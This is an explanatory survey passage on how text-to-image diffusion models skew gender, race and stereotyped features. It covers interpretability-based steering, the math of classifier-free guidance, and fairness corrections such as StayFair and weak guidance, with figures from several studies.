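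Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, changed activity in the narrow middle layer of the U-Net, the type of denoiser used in older versions of Stable Diffusion. A single neuron there can respond to several unrelated things, so they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the neurons' activity as a much longer list of features, with only a few active at a time. They used a classifier to help find the features that most affected apparent gender, age or race. They strengthened or weakened those features, then converted the list back into ordinary activity.

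Changing the features in Stable Diffusion reduced the average gender imbalance across four occupations from the equivalent of a 90–10 split to about 53–47. Age groups also came out nearly equal, but racial imbalance fell by only 28%. Because changing the features changed the people in the pictures, this is much stronger evidence than a similarity or an overlap.

The researchers found several features that affected gender, rather than a single one. One controlled short hair and another a mustache. A feature for people posing side-on affected both gender and age, because that pose often appeared with older men. If the word "man" activates several such features together, it can change the pose as well as the person.

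### Steering newer models

FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 replace the U-Net with a transformer that processes words and image patches in the same attention operation. The words still influence the patches, but the patches now also change the words' vectors as the image forms.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, looked for the layers that matter most in these models. They ran pairs of prompts that named the same occupation but a different gender or race, starting both runs from the same noise. During the early steps, they copied one layer's output for the image patches from the first run into the second. If the second picture then moved closer to the first, that layer must carry some of the difference between them.

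Layers 2, 18, 26 and 54 stood out in FLUX.1-dev, as did layers 0, 1, 3, 19, 21 and 22 in Stable Diffusion 3. From the attention weights, Chen and colleagues infer that the early layers set the layout, that layer 18 in FLUX and layer 3 in Stable Diffusion bring in the meaning of the group word, and that late layers spread it across the image. But the test compared whole pictures, so a layer could score well by changing the composition rather than the person's gender.

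They then learned a vector for each of these layers and added it to the image patches, but not to the words, during the early steps. In a test on 100 occupations, the gender balance in FLUX went from the equivalent of 96–4 to 70–30, and Stable Diffusion 3 improved by about as much. Racial balance also improved in both models.

The choice of layers mattered less than the theory suggests. In Stable Diffusion 3, vectors at randomly chosen layers produced about two-thirds of the improvement in gender balance. The method for making the vectors mattered more, since simply subtracting one run's activity from the other's produced no improvement.

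In Stable Diffusion 3, the vectors for a prompt with no gender or race soon drifted toward those for the stereotyped version of the prompt. When Chen and colleagues steered only the image patches, the words' vectors moved the other way, so the picture does influence the words. To show that this feedback from picture to words strengthens the stereotype, they would also need to block it and check whether the pictures become less skewed.

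### Changing the person but not the house

Methods that change the race of a person in an image can also change the rest of the scene. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, give the example of the prompt "face of successful man with his house". When two earlier methods made the man Black or Indian, they also altered the house, sometimes making it look poor or run-down. Such a change would reduce a skew in who appears but introduce a stereotype about where they live.

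Park and colleagues changed the cross-attention in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to keep a group's name from affecting the whole image. They added a small network that takes each image patch and computes how much weight to give an extra word, such as "female". During training, masks marked the person in each picture, and the network was penalized for giving the word any weight elsewhere. Generating new pictures requires no masks.

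On prompts that placed a worker in a setting, such as a carpenter in a workshop, the average gender split went from about 86–14 to 53–47. The pictures also stayed close to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.62 for one of the earlier methods. So limiting where the word acts is one way to change the person without changing the scene much.

Park and colleagues picked a gender at random, with equal odds, for each picture, so the even split shows only that their network could produce whichever gender they picked. The network also learned from pictures that Stable Diffusion had made from prompts like "a female person". If the women in those pictures all looked alike, the network would have learned to add the same sort of woman to every scene while leaving the house unchanged.

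### Why control over gender doesn't explain sameness

Someone could use a gender direction to turn half the people in Midjourney's hundred images of Indians into women, but they might all still be over 60, with the same beads and wrinkles.

This may be because steering adds the same vector to every picture's internal features. If two pictures have features h₁ and h₂, adding c to both leaves the difference between them unchanged: (h₁ + c) − (h₂ + c) = h₁ − h₂. The whole set of pictures shifts without spreading out. Later layers could still increase or reduce the variety, and *FAIRFLOW* also rescales the features after adding the vector, so the net effect would have to be measured. These intervention studies measured how evenly groups appeared across occupations and how well image quality was preserved, but not how much people within one group differed.

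The copying method could help answer that question. Researchers could generate many pictures of "an Indian person", replace one layer's output with the same layer's output for "a person", and measure how alike the results are. If the pictures became more varied but the people still looked Indian, that layer would be a likely cause of the lost variety. The test might find no such layer if the training pictures captioned "Indian" already lacked variety.

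## Why guidance favours distinctive features

Pictures generated from the prompt "an Indian person" may lack variety even if the training pictures with that caption are varied. This is because most systems use classifier-free guidance, so they don't sample from the distribution that the denoiser learned. In theory, guidance favours whatever distinguishes pictures that match the prompt from all other pictures.

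### The guidance formula

If v_c is the denoiser's prediction with the prompt and v_∅ is its prediction with the null prompt, the formula from Ho and Salimans is

v_guided = v_∅ + w·(v_c − v_∅)

At w = 1 this equals v_c. At w = 5, the default in Lens, the result is five times as far from the null prediction as v_c is. The same network makes both predictions. During training, developers remove the captions from a random fraction of the examples, so the network also learns to denoise pictures without captions. Ho and Salimans found that removing 10% or 20% of captions worked about equally well and that removing half was worse.

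The formula implies a particular distribution of pictures. Apart from a term that both predictions share, a perfect denoiser's prediction gives the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable fastest. In mathematical terms, this is the gradient of the log probability, ∇ log p. Write p(x|c) for how probable picture x is given prompt c, and p(x) for how probable it is with the null prompt. Then guidance combines the two gradients like this:

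∇ log p(x) + w·[∇ log p(x|c) − ∇ log p(x)] = ∇ log { p(x|c)·[p(x|c)/p(x)]^(w−1) }

The right-hand side is the gradient for a new distribution, the target, in which the probability of each picture is proportional to

p(x|c)·[p(x|c)/p(x)]^(w−1)

The square bracket is a likelihood ratio, which compares how common a picture is under the prompt with how common it is in the whole training set. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) describes guidance as reweighting pictures by this ratio. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is also proportional to the probability that picture x has caption c, so Ho and Salimans call it an implicit classifier. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) explains that when w is above 1, guidance gives extra weight to pictures that this classifier assigns to the prompt.

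Favouring distinctive features is useful for most prompts. Someone who asks for a red cube on a blue sphere wants a picture that clearly shows one. But guidance works the same way on "a Mexican person", so it favours pictures from which a viewer could easily guess the word "Mexican".

Ho and Salimans computed the target for three classes of points on a plane, each forming a round cloud. As guidance increased, each class moved away from the other two and most of it shrank into a smaller region. They also tested guidance on models that draw a named class, such as a malamute. A score that compares the whole set of generated images with real ones was best at w = 1.1 for small images and w = 1.3 for larger ones. A second score, which is higher for images that are easy to classify, kept rising up to w = 5, the highest value they tried. Developers who choose a high guidance scale for text prompts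 probably make a similar trade. Ho and Salimans warned that the loss of diversity could do harm where parts of the data are underrepresented.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose that every training picture shows a person, and that a certain hat appears in 20% of a group's pictures and 5% of all pictures. The likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.05 = 4 for pictures with the hat and 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 for pictures without it. At w = 2, the formula multiplies each share by its ratio once, which gives 0.80 with the hat and 0.67 without. Rescaling these shares to add up to 1 puts the hat in 54% of the pictures. Each further unit of w multiplies the odds of a hat by 4/0.84, or 4.75.

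| Guidance scale | Pictures with the hat | Chance that two pictures differ in this respect | Pictures with the hat, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 20% | 32% | 60% |
| w = 2 | 54% | 50% | 98% |
| w = 3 | 85% | 26% | over 99.9% |
| w = 4 | 96% | 7% | over 99.9% |

The pictures first become more varied in this respect, and become uniform only at higher settings.

In the last column, captions name the group more often when the hat is visible, which raises the share of hats from 20% to 60% before guidance is applied. The baseline stays at 5%, because the null prompt's prediction comes from pictures whose captions the developers removed at random. The likelihood ratio for the hat is therefore 12 instead of 4, and even mild guidance puts the hat in nearly every picture.

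Guidance could therefore explain some of what captions can't. Without guidance, captions would have to name the group about 400 times as often when the hat is present as when it is absent to raise the hat's share from 20% to 99%. With guidance at w = 2 and the same 5% baseline, nine times as often would be enough. At w = 5, the formula gives 99% even if captions name the group equally often with and without the hat.

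The formula also makes distinctive features appear together more often. Suppose a group has three features like the hat, which occur independently. Without extra guidance, 0.8% of the group's pictures show all three, compared with 61% at w = 3. A process like this could help produce old men who each have a turban, prayer beads and a forehead mark, although the training pictures may also have contained that combination.

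Guidance makes features that vary in degree more extreme. If hat brims average 12 cm in the group's pictures and 8 cm in all pictures, and both sets of widths follow bell curves with the same spread, then the average at w = 3 is 8 + 3 × (12 − 8) = 20 cm. The hats become bigger as well as more common, as in a caricature.

### The resemblance to human stereotypes

The target has the same form as one version of Bordalo and colleagues' formula for human stereotypes, which multiplies each type's true share of the group by its likelihood ratio to the power θ. In guidance, θ = w − 1, pictures replace types of person, and the null prompt replaces the comparison group.

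Guidance compares pictures that fit a prompt like "an Indian person" with everything in the training data, even though the prompt names no comparison group. Landscapes and product photographs are part of that baseline, but they lower p(x) by the same factor for every picture of a person, and that factor cancels when the formula rescales the shares. In effect, the comparison is with all the people in the training data. A type of clothing that is common across much of the world will still have a high likelihood ratio if it is rare in the web pictures that developers collected.

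Guidance and human stereotyping can be described by the same mathematical form, but this isn't evidence that they share a cause. Engineers adopted guidance because it made pictures sharper and closer to the prompt, and the method doesn't imitate human memory. Guidance may also exaggerate group differences more than people usually do. A guidance scale of 5 corresponds to θ = 4, which would raise the share of over-65s in the Florida example from 17% to 44%, whereas the survey evidence on political groups suggested that human stereotypes are fairly mild.

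### Why real samplers miss the target

Even with a perfect denoiser, guided sampling doesn't produce the target distribution. To do that, the sampler would need the gradient for the target distribution *with noise added*, at every noise level. Guidance instead adds noise to the two original distributions and then applies the likelihood ratio, which gives a different gradient. For instance, when a picture is still almost pure noise, nobody can tell whether it will contain a hat, so the ratio can hardly depend on the hat.

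Guidance can make samples differ greatly from the target distribution. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, studied a simple one-dimensional case with two clusters, where the prompt selects one of them. Strong guidance piled the samples up at the edge of that cluster. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, cite later work in which this edge effect disappears in high dimensions, so it may not apply to images. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) found that any extra guidance also makes samples deviate from the target in models that generate discrete symbols instead of pixel values.

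Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, worked out the exact distribution for samplers that add no new randomness after the starting noise. It is the target multiplied by

exp( −½·w(w − 1) ∫ g(s)²·‖∇ log p_s(x_s|c) − ∇ log p_s(x_s)‖² ds )

Here x_s is the noisy picture at time s on the path that ends at x, p_s is the distribution with the noise at time s added, and g depends on how quickly the noise changes. The integral adds up how much the two predictions differ along the path. The more they differ, the less often the sampler produces x, compared with the target.

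Jiang and Ma tested this effect with ten points evenly spaced around a circle, all equally likely under the null prompt. The prompt made four neighboring points twice as likely as the other six. Because those four are equally common and equally distinctive, the target distribution gives them equal shares at any guidance scale. In 200,000 samples, however, the rarest of the four appeared 67% as often as the most frequent at w = 3, and only 10% as often at w = 9. The two points at the ends of the row nearly disappeared, while the two in the middle remained. The formula closely predicted these shares.

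### Three stages of sampling

The two surviving points are closest to the average of the four. Jin and colleagues explain why that matters by dividing guided sampling into three stages. In their mathematical model, the pictures for a prompt form several modes, which are round clusters of equal width. The pictures for the null prompt form a single, wider cluster centred on zero.

We can illustrate the model with the imaginary country where 80% of people wear shirts and 20% wear robes, placing shirts at +1 on a line and robes at −1. At the start of sampling, noise hides everything, so the denoiser's best guess of the clean picture is the average. This is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 with the prompt and 0 with the null prompt. Guidance at w = 5 turns these guesses into 0 + 5 × (0.6 − 0) = 3, far beyond the shirts at +1.

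Jin and colleagues call the early part of sampling the "direction shift" stage. They prove that guided paths in this stage are on average closer to the scaled mean (w times the average of the modes) than unguided paths are. The average lies on the side of the larger mode, so most paths move in that direction before the picture contains any recognizable clothing.

In the next stage, mode separation, the noise has fallen enough for the modes to pull paths in different directions. For this stage the proof covers only two modes, which must be equally far from zero. The smaller mode is surrounded by a region from which every path leads to it, and this region is the same at any guidance scale. But few paths reach this region, because the first stage has already sent most of them toward the larger mode. A second proof shows that paths close enough to the scaled mean end up at the larger mode, and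 that the area that counts as close enough grows as the mean is scaled up.

In the last stage, called concentration, each path has settled on a mode, and guidance pulls it more strongly toward that mode's center. Two guided paths that start close together in the same mode end up more alike than they would without extra guidance. The proof of this result requires the modes to be well separated and narrower than the null prompt's cluster.

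The first and last stages would reduce variety in different ways. Direction shift changes how many people wear shirts rather than robes. Concentration makes the shirt wearers look more like each other, which could help explain why so many generated people seem to have nearly the same face.

Jin and colleagues tested these ideas on Stable Diffusion 3.5. To test the first stage, they switched guidance between w = 3 and w = 9 after 20% of the steps. With the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", strong guidance, whether only early or throughout, mostly produced large windows and cool colors. Switching from weak to strong guidance gave more varied rooms. With "A man standing in front of a mirror in a room", strong early guidance mostly produced a man in a dark shirt facing a tall rectangular mirror. The sets of pictures were selected, and the researchers didn't count how often each type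 appeared.

For the last stage, the researchers started from identical noise, made small random changes after 20% of the steps, and measured how much the finished pictures differed. For one prompt, a futuristic city, the average squared difference was 0.0103 when the guidance strength w stayed at 3 and 0.0025 when w was raised to 5 at the end. The cars in the second set were almost identical. However, the second schedule also lowered w to 1 in the middle of sampling, so the late guidance may not account for the whole difference.

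### The most common type or the most distinctive?

The target formula for guidance favours the most distinctive type, which for a social group may be a small minority. In this three-stage account, however, guidance favours the most common type. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2026) takes the same view, saying that guidance concentrates images around the "dominant modes". In its demonstration with two rings of points, the inner ring has 80% of the probability, and guidance stops producing points on the outer ring.

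The conflict comes from assumptions about the null prompt. In Jin and colleagues' two-mode case, the modes are equally far from the center of the null prompt's cluster, so they are equally likely without the prompt. If shirts and robes are equally common in the baseline, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for shirts and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for robes. The more common type is then also the more distinctive, and the two accounts agree.

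They differ when the baseline is uneven. In the imaginary example, 99% of people elsewhere wear shirts, so the null prompt's first guess is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98. The prompt's guess is still 0.6, which is now on the robe side of the baseline. Guidance multiplies this difference by w, which gives 0.98 + w × (0.6 − 0.98).

| Guidance scale | First guess, even baseline | Robes in the target, even baseline | First guess, 99% shirts in baseline | Robes in the target, 99% shirts in baseline |
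|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 0.6 | 20% | 0.6 | 20% |
| w = 3 | 1.8 | 1.5% | −0.16 | 99.4% |
| w = 5 | 3.0 | 0.1% | −0.92 | over 99.99% |

Stronger guidance moves the first guess further toward shirts when the baseline is even, but the same formula moves it almost all the way to robes when the baseline is uneven. The country's people are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the baseline.

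Both predictions change as the noise falls, so the first guess doesn't settle how each picture turns out. If the starting noise favored a shirt, the final picture may still show one. The share of robes would probably be less extreme than in the target, but only measurements on real models can show how large the effect is.

Group prompts are probably closer to the uneven case. A sombrero is rare in pictures of Mexicans but much rarer in pictures of everyone else. A prompt for a clean bathroom distinguishes less clearly between kinds of window. Researchers who study prompts like the bathroom one could easily conclude that guidance just favours whatever is common.

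Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, make a similar assumption to Jin and colleagues, that every mode is equally far from the null prompt's average. Guidance also has two effects in their exact solution. It multiplies each mode's distance from that average by w, which exaggerates the mode's distinctive features, and it concentrates pictures around the one that the sampler would make from a starting noise of all zeros. This concentration has a limit, so even very strong guidance doesn't reduce everything to a single picture. They also assume that the pictures have the same spread with and without the prompt, which they themselves call unrealistic.

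They tested the second effect on FLUX-Klein-9B with prompts whose pictures split almost evenly between two types at w = 1, such as subjects facing left or right, or flowers of two colors. An all-zero start often gave distorted pictures, so they approximated it by removing the coarse patterns from ordinary noise. As w increased, the type that appeared in the picture generated from this start made up a growing share of 512 samples, although the other type never disappeared. This type can't have gained share by being more common, since the two were about equally common at w = 1. It could have gained share by being more distinctive, if it was the rarer type without the prompt.

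### Changing the strength during sampling

If strong guidance removes types early in generation and makes pictures alike later, a system could use less guidance at the start and end and more in the middle. Jin and colleagues tried a schedule that starts near w = 1, rises in a straight line to almost twice the nominal scale, and falls back again. For a nominal scale of 9, the peak is about 17 and the average strength is still 9.

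They compared it with constant guidance in Stable Diffusion 3.5, using 16 images for each of 1,000 captions. At w = 9 with 10 sampling steps, their measure of variety rose from 1.08 under constant guidance to 1.22, and a model trained to predict human preferences scored the images much higher. With 20 steps, variety rose only from 1.20 to 1.23. Much of the benefit at 10 steps may therefore come from avoiding the damage that strong constant guidance does when there are few steps.

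Some of their results don't fit the theory well. With constant guidance and 10 steps, variety was about the same at w = 9 as at w = 3. Variety was also higher when the guidance schedule peaked after 20% of the steps than after 80% (1.22 versus 1.16), although according to the theory, early guidance causes the loss of whole types. This may be partly because images made with strong guidance had very saturated colors, and color distortions can increase the differences a computer measures between images.

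Jiang and Ma warn that the Vendi score, their measure of variety, can rise when image quality falls. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the score fell from 6.54 at a guidance strength of w = 3 to 5.18 at w = 11, then rose to 5.67 at w = 23 as the pictures deteriorated.

Their own schedule corrects for the uneven effect of constant guidance. With a standard noise schedule, their formula weights the noisiest moment about 200 times as heavily as the cleanest one, so they reduce guidance early on. They also reduce it at the very end, where the denoiser's errors matter most. With a simplified version on the circle of points at w = 9, the rarest of the four favoured points appeared 81% as often as the most frequent one, up from 10%.

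The gains were smaller in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows Jiang and Ma's results with only eight sampling steps, and higher is better for both scores. The interval schedule, which comes from earlier work, turns off extra guidance for the first and last fifth of sampling.

| Schedule | Variety (Vendi score) | Predicted human preference |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, w = 7 | 5.40 | −0.104 |
| Jiang and Ma's schedule, average w = 7 | 5.71 | −0.115 |
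| Interval schedule, average w = 7 | 5.95 | −0.255 |
| Constant, w = 3 | 6.54 | −0.503 |

Lowering the guidance scale restored the most variety but made the pictures much less appealing. Jiang and Ma's schedule restored about a quarter as much variety with almost no drop in predicted preference.

These tests used captions of everyday scenes, so the extra variety could be in windows, colors or camera angles. In the imaginary country example, weak early guidance would keep the first guess near 0.6, on the shirt side, so these schedules might also reduce caricature. Researchers would need to test this by running the schedules on prompts that name a social group and counting the images that show stereotyped features such as robes.

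## How much guidance changes who appears

If guidance favors whatever distinguishes a prompt's pictures from all others, changing the guidance scale should change who appears in them. Researchers can test this on an open model by generating pictures at several scales with the same denoiser and counting how many people from each group appear. So far they have mostly counted men and women in pictures from neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a CEO", partly because software can label gender more easily than it can recognize a stereotype. The results are direct evidence about each group's share of the pictures, but only indirect evidence about prompts that name a group, such as "a Mexican person".

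### Model bias and guidance bias

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, divide a skew into two parts. Let Q_w be the share of women at guidance scale w, T the share that someone considers fair, and r a reference scale. Then

Q_w − T = (Q_w − Q_r) + (Q_r − T)

The guidance bias, Q_w − Q_r, is how far the share moves when the scale changes from r to w. The model bias, Q_r − T, is the gap that already exists at the reference scale. Suppose the fair share T is 50%, and women appear in 35% of a model's images at w = 1 and 20% at w = 5. If the reference is w = 1, the model bias is −15 points and the guidance bias at w = 5 is also −15 points. If the reference is w = 5, the whole 30-point gap counts as model bias. So the split separates what the denoiser learned from what guidance added only when the reference is w = 1.

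The study tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 klein 9B Base. For each of 33 occupations, the researchers used the prompt "A photo of the face of a/an…" at five guidance scales, and made 100 images with each of three random seeds. CLIP labeled the gender of each person, and the researchers discarded images when its confidence was below 70%, which may have removed some people who didn't look conventionally male or female. They measured guidance bias as the difference between the highest and lowest share of women across the five scales.

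On FLUX.2, that range averaged 15.9 percentage points. At each occupation's most skewed setting, the share of women was on average 44.3 points from an even split, the equivalent of 94–6. Guidance could therefore account for some of the skew, but probably not most of it.

Percentage points may understate how much guidance changes the images for jobs that are already very skewed. If women appear in 3% of a model's images for "a mechanic" at w = 1, stronger guidance can lower that share by at most 3 points, even if it removes every woman.

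The range also depends on the lowest guidance scale tested. Kim and colleagues trained a small model on handwritten digits colored red or green, with the share of red rising from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. At w = 1, the model's share of red for each digit was within about 2 points of the training data. This supports the theory that a denoiser without extra guidance roughly reproduces its data, at least in a very simple case. The gap grew as w increased, and about two-thirds of the change came between the two lowest scales. The test of Stable Diffusion 1.5 started at w = 2.5, so it may have missed much of the effect.

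### Why guidance added men more often than women

Kim and colleagues tested whether guidance simply favors the real-world majority. They wrote four prompts for each of the 25 occupations with US workforce statistics, which gave 52 prompts for jobs that mostly men do and 48 for jobs that mostly women do. On FLUX.2, going from the lowest guidance scale to the highest strengthened the real-world majority for 96.2% of the male-majority prompts but only 39.6% of the female-majority ones. On Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were much closer, at 75.0% and 70.8%.

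Some of the FLUX.2 gap may come from how the study defined a majority. It classifies photographers (50.7% women) and professors (52.3% women) as female-majority jobs. If a model already draws mostly male photographers and guidance increases the share of men, the study counts this as a failure to strengthen the female majority, even though guidance has strengthened the majority in the pictures.

The researchers' explanation is that the null prompt leans female. From the lowest guidance scale to the highest, jobs that started above a certain share of women tended to gain women, and jobs that started below it tended to lose them. The dividing line was 61% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% for FLUX.2, whereas it would be 50% if guidance favored whichever gender was in the majority.

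This fits the formula for the target distribution, which multiplies each share by its likelihood ratio. Suppose that women are 63% of the people in pictures from the null prompt and 55% of those in a job's pictures at w = 1. Women are the majority in the job's pictures, but their share is below the baseline, so raising w lowers it further. At w = 5, the formula gives a share of about a quarter.

To check the explanation, Kim and colleagues shifted the null prompt's encoding toward "male". The dividing line moved from 61% to 52% on Stable Diffusion 3, and from 63% to 50% on FLUX.2. The difference in how strongly guidance amplified male and female skews fell from 3.8 points to 0.3 on Stable Diffusion 3, but only from 8.2 to 4.7 on FLUX.2. Since nothing else changed, this is good evidence that the null prompt causes some of the asymmetry, though something else must also contribute on FLUX.2.

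The dividing line only roughly indicates who appears in the null prompt's pictures. In the test with colored digits, red and green were equally common overall, but the line was at 45%.

That test also gave the clearest evidence that guidance doesn't simply follow the majority. Here the researchers used an older method, classifier guidance, in which a separate classifier steers the denoiser. They trained one classifier on the original digits and another on a copy with the color shares reversed. With the same denoiser, the two classifiers pushed the colors in opposite directions.

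It's unclear why the newer models' images lean female on null prompts. Their training data isn't public, and web images are usually reported to lean male. Kim and colleagues suggest that the developers may have rebalanced gender in training. If so, adding women to the data as a whole may have caused guidance to push many jobs further toward men. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION, the dividing line was on the male side of 50%.

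The same thing could happen with group prompts. If half the people in a model's pictures of Indians are women at w = 1, men are more common in those pictures than in a baseline of 63% women, and the formula lowers the share of women to about 11% at w = 5. Guidance could therefore remove most of the women from a model's pictures of Indians even if the model hasn't learned a stereotype that Indians are men. No one seems to have tested this, and Midjourney's null prompt may be nothing like FLUX.2's.

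### Correcting the null prompt

Kim and colleagues also worked out when guidance leaves group shares alone. Let f be the likelihood ratio of a picture, which measures how strongly it suggests the prompt. If we start from the pictures that the model would make at w = 1, then in the target distribution

(women / men at scale w) = (women / men at w = 1) × (average of f^(w−1) for women) / (average of f^(w−1) for men)

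If f has the same distribution for women as for men, the last fraction is 1 at every scale and the shares don't change. Their proof covers the target distribution in general, but it covers a real sampler's output only in an idealized case where the data follow a bell curve.

With classifier guidance, a developer can train the classifier to come close to this condition. Kim and colleagues did so for a model that generates celebrity faces, and the range in the share of women among smiling faces fell from 20.6 percentage points to 3.5.

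Classifier-free guidance has no separate classifier to train, so their method, StayFair, changes the null prompt instead:

new null encoding = old null encoding + α·d

Here d is the direction from "female" to "male" in the text encoder, scaled to a standard length, and α sets how far to move the null prompt along it. If the null prompt becomes more male, guidance pushes the picture less toward men. StayFair picks a different α for each occupation.

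On FLUX.2, this cut the average range from 15.9 points to 8.4, and the pictures matched their prompts about as well as before. The table shows how many percentage points the share of women was from an even split at each occupation's most skewed setting.

| Model | Guidance scales tested | Ordinary guidance | StayFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.5 to 12.5 | 32.5 | 30.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 1.5 to 7.5 | 43.0 | 36.6 |
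| FLUX.2 | 1 to 5 | 44.3 | 36.0 |

Even with StayFair, FLUX.2's pictures were as skewed as an 86–14 split. StayFair is meant to keep a group's share steady as the guidance scale changes, not to move it toward 50%, so a model that draws 10% women at w = 1 should still draw about 10% at other scales.

Finding the best α for an occupation requires generating many test images, but a quicker version estimates it from ten. On Stable Diffusion 3, the quick version lowered the range from 9.9 points to 8.6, while the full search lowered it to 7.8.

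Kim and colleagues also tried StayFair on copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other methods had adjusted to draw more equal numbers of men and women. In one copy, adjusted at w = 7.5, the share of women still varied by 19.3 points across the scales. StayFair reduced that to 9.4 points. A developer who balances a model at one setting can't assume it will stay balanced when users choose another. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also warns that a higher guidance scale can change which groups appear.

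Race was harder to correct. With four racial groups on Stable Diffusion 3, StayFair reduced the range only from 20.2 points to 16.0. The effect of guidance also differed between jobs, which is another reason to doubt that guidance simply favors the majority. In images of authors, the largest group's share grew and a smaller group's shrank, but the reverse happened for singers and scientists.

In principle, a developer could use the same idea to keep guidance from adding hats to pictures of Mexicans, by shifting the null prompt toward people in hats. But the developer would first have to know that hats were the problem, and then repeat this for every other stereotyped feature.

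### Colors, steps and added noise

The number of sampling steps can affect a skew, as guidance does. Roos and colleagues trained small models on deliberately skewed data, then varied only the sampling settings. In one dataset, each digit usually appeared on its own background color. In another, which contained faces, at least 95% of the young people were women and at least 95% of the old people were men. On both datasets, stronger guidance produced more skewed pictures. With weak guidance and few steps, the pictures could be less skewed than the training data.

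One result doesn't fit the target formula. In a version with ten colors, 90% of the nines in the training data had a gray background. Gray was much rarer among other digits, so its likelihood ratio for nines was about 9, and guidance should have given nearly all the nines gray backgrounds. At w = 13, however, the gray backgrounds disappeared. Roos and colleagues point out that guidance pushes pictures away from the average of all the backgrounds, and gray is close to that average because it is in the middle of the color range. Strong colors at the edges of the range, like red and blue, appeared as expected.

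So a feature can be very common in a group and distinctive of it, and still disappear under very strong guidance if it looks like a blend of everything else. A sombrero doesn't look like an average of all hats, so strong guidance probably wouldn't remove sombreros from pictures of Mexicans. The effect might apply to skin tone, which varies along a scale. Guidance could push a group with a medium skin tone in odd directions, but researchers would have to test that on real pictures of people.

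The number of sampling steps also affected who appeared. Roos and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and used between 6 and 250 steps. As the number of steps increased, the share of women fell from 5.1% to 1.3%, with men making up the rest. A score that predicts how much people will like a picture stopped improving after fairly few steps, while the skew kept growing.

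This test varied the steps but not the guidance scale, so it doesn't measure the effect of guidance on Stable Diffusion. It also has no figure for the share of women among lawyers in the training data, so the extra skew might move the model's images closer to that data or further from it. But it shows that two audits of the same model can get different results just because they used different numbers of steps.

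Some samplers add fresh noise to the picture between steps. In the small models, Roos and colleagues found that more added noise meant more skew, although they had expected it to produce more of the rarer types. Adding noise had this effect only at intermediate noise levels, roughly when the model was settling on a background color. They suggest that most paths lead to the common type, so a random jump is more likely to land on one of those paths than to leave one, but they didn't test this directly. They also think that taking very few steps causes numerical errors that push some pictures toward rarer types.

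### Bringing back people the model can already draw

A model that almost never draws a female CEO can still draw one when the prompt asks for her. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*, tried to bring such people back without retraining the model. (The team shares a member with the StayFair study but is otherwise different.)

Kim and colleagues first looked for starting noise that leads to the rarer type. They generated pictures of female CEOs, added noise until the pictures looked like random starting points, and then denoised them with the prompt "A photo of a CEO". This produced women more often than ordinary starting noise did. They conclude that the starting points that lead to women form clusters, which they call "minority regions". The theory of guided sampling also includes a region from which every path leads to the smaller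 mode. However, the test could give the same result if the noised pictures kept faint traces of the original women.

Researchers tested whether weakening the prompt's influence would reduce gender imbalance in images from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They generated 1,000 images at each of five guidance scales for doctors, CEOs, nurses and teachers. Lower scales reduced the majority gender's share, but the images also matched their prompts less well. Adding random noise to the prompt's encoding early in sampling had similar effects.

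Their method, called weak guidance, picks "male" or "female" at random for each picture and adds that word's direction to the prompt's encoding, without lowering the guidance scale. It adds the direction only to the end marker and the filler after the user's words, so the direction has less power to override those words. When a prompt asked for a man in one of eight occupations, at least 90% of the pictures still showed a man.

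The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The training figures come from Seshadri and colleagues' work on the amplification paradox, so differences between captions and prompts may explain much of the gap between the training images and those generated at the standard guidance setting.

| People counted | Training images | Standard method | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female CEOs | 15.0% | 3.0% | 38.9% |
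| Female doctors | 40.8% | 8.1% | 33.4% |
| Female pilots | 30.4% | 15.0% | 40.8% |
| Female technicians | 31.2% | 0.7% | 16.4% |
| Male fashion designers | 24.0% | 7.8% | 45.1% |
| Male librarians | 25.6% | 19.4% | 42.1% |
| Male teachers | 37.0% | 22.2% | 49.2% |
| Male nurses | 11.2% | 0.7% | 3.9% |

The method worked well for teachers and badly for nurses. It also made the racial mix more even. The share of librarians shown as white, for example, fell from 89% to 52%. On Stable Diffusion 3, the average distance from an even gender split fell from 48 points to 35.

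These figures don't show how much people of the same gender differ from each other. The same limitation applies to Park and colleagues' method, which also picked a gender at random for each picture.

In the StayFair study, Kim and colleagues found that the added word worked less well at low guidance scales, because weakening guidance also weakens the word's effect.

### What is missing for group prompts

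No published study seems to have varied the guidance scale for prompts naming a nationality, an ethnicity or a disability and measured the effect on stereotypes or variety. In *Minority-Focused Text-to-Image Generation via Prompt Optimization*, Um and Ye (2024) attribute image models' tendency to produce common kinds of picture largely to guidance, but by "minority" they mean any unusual picture, not a social group.

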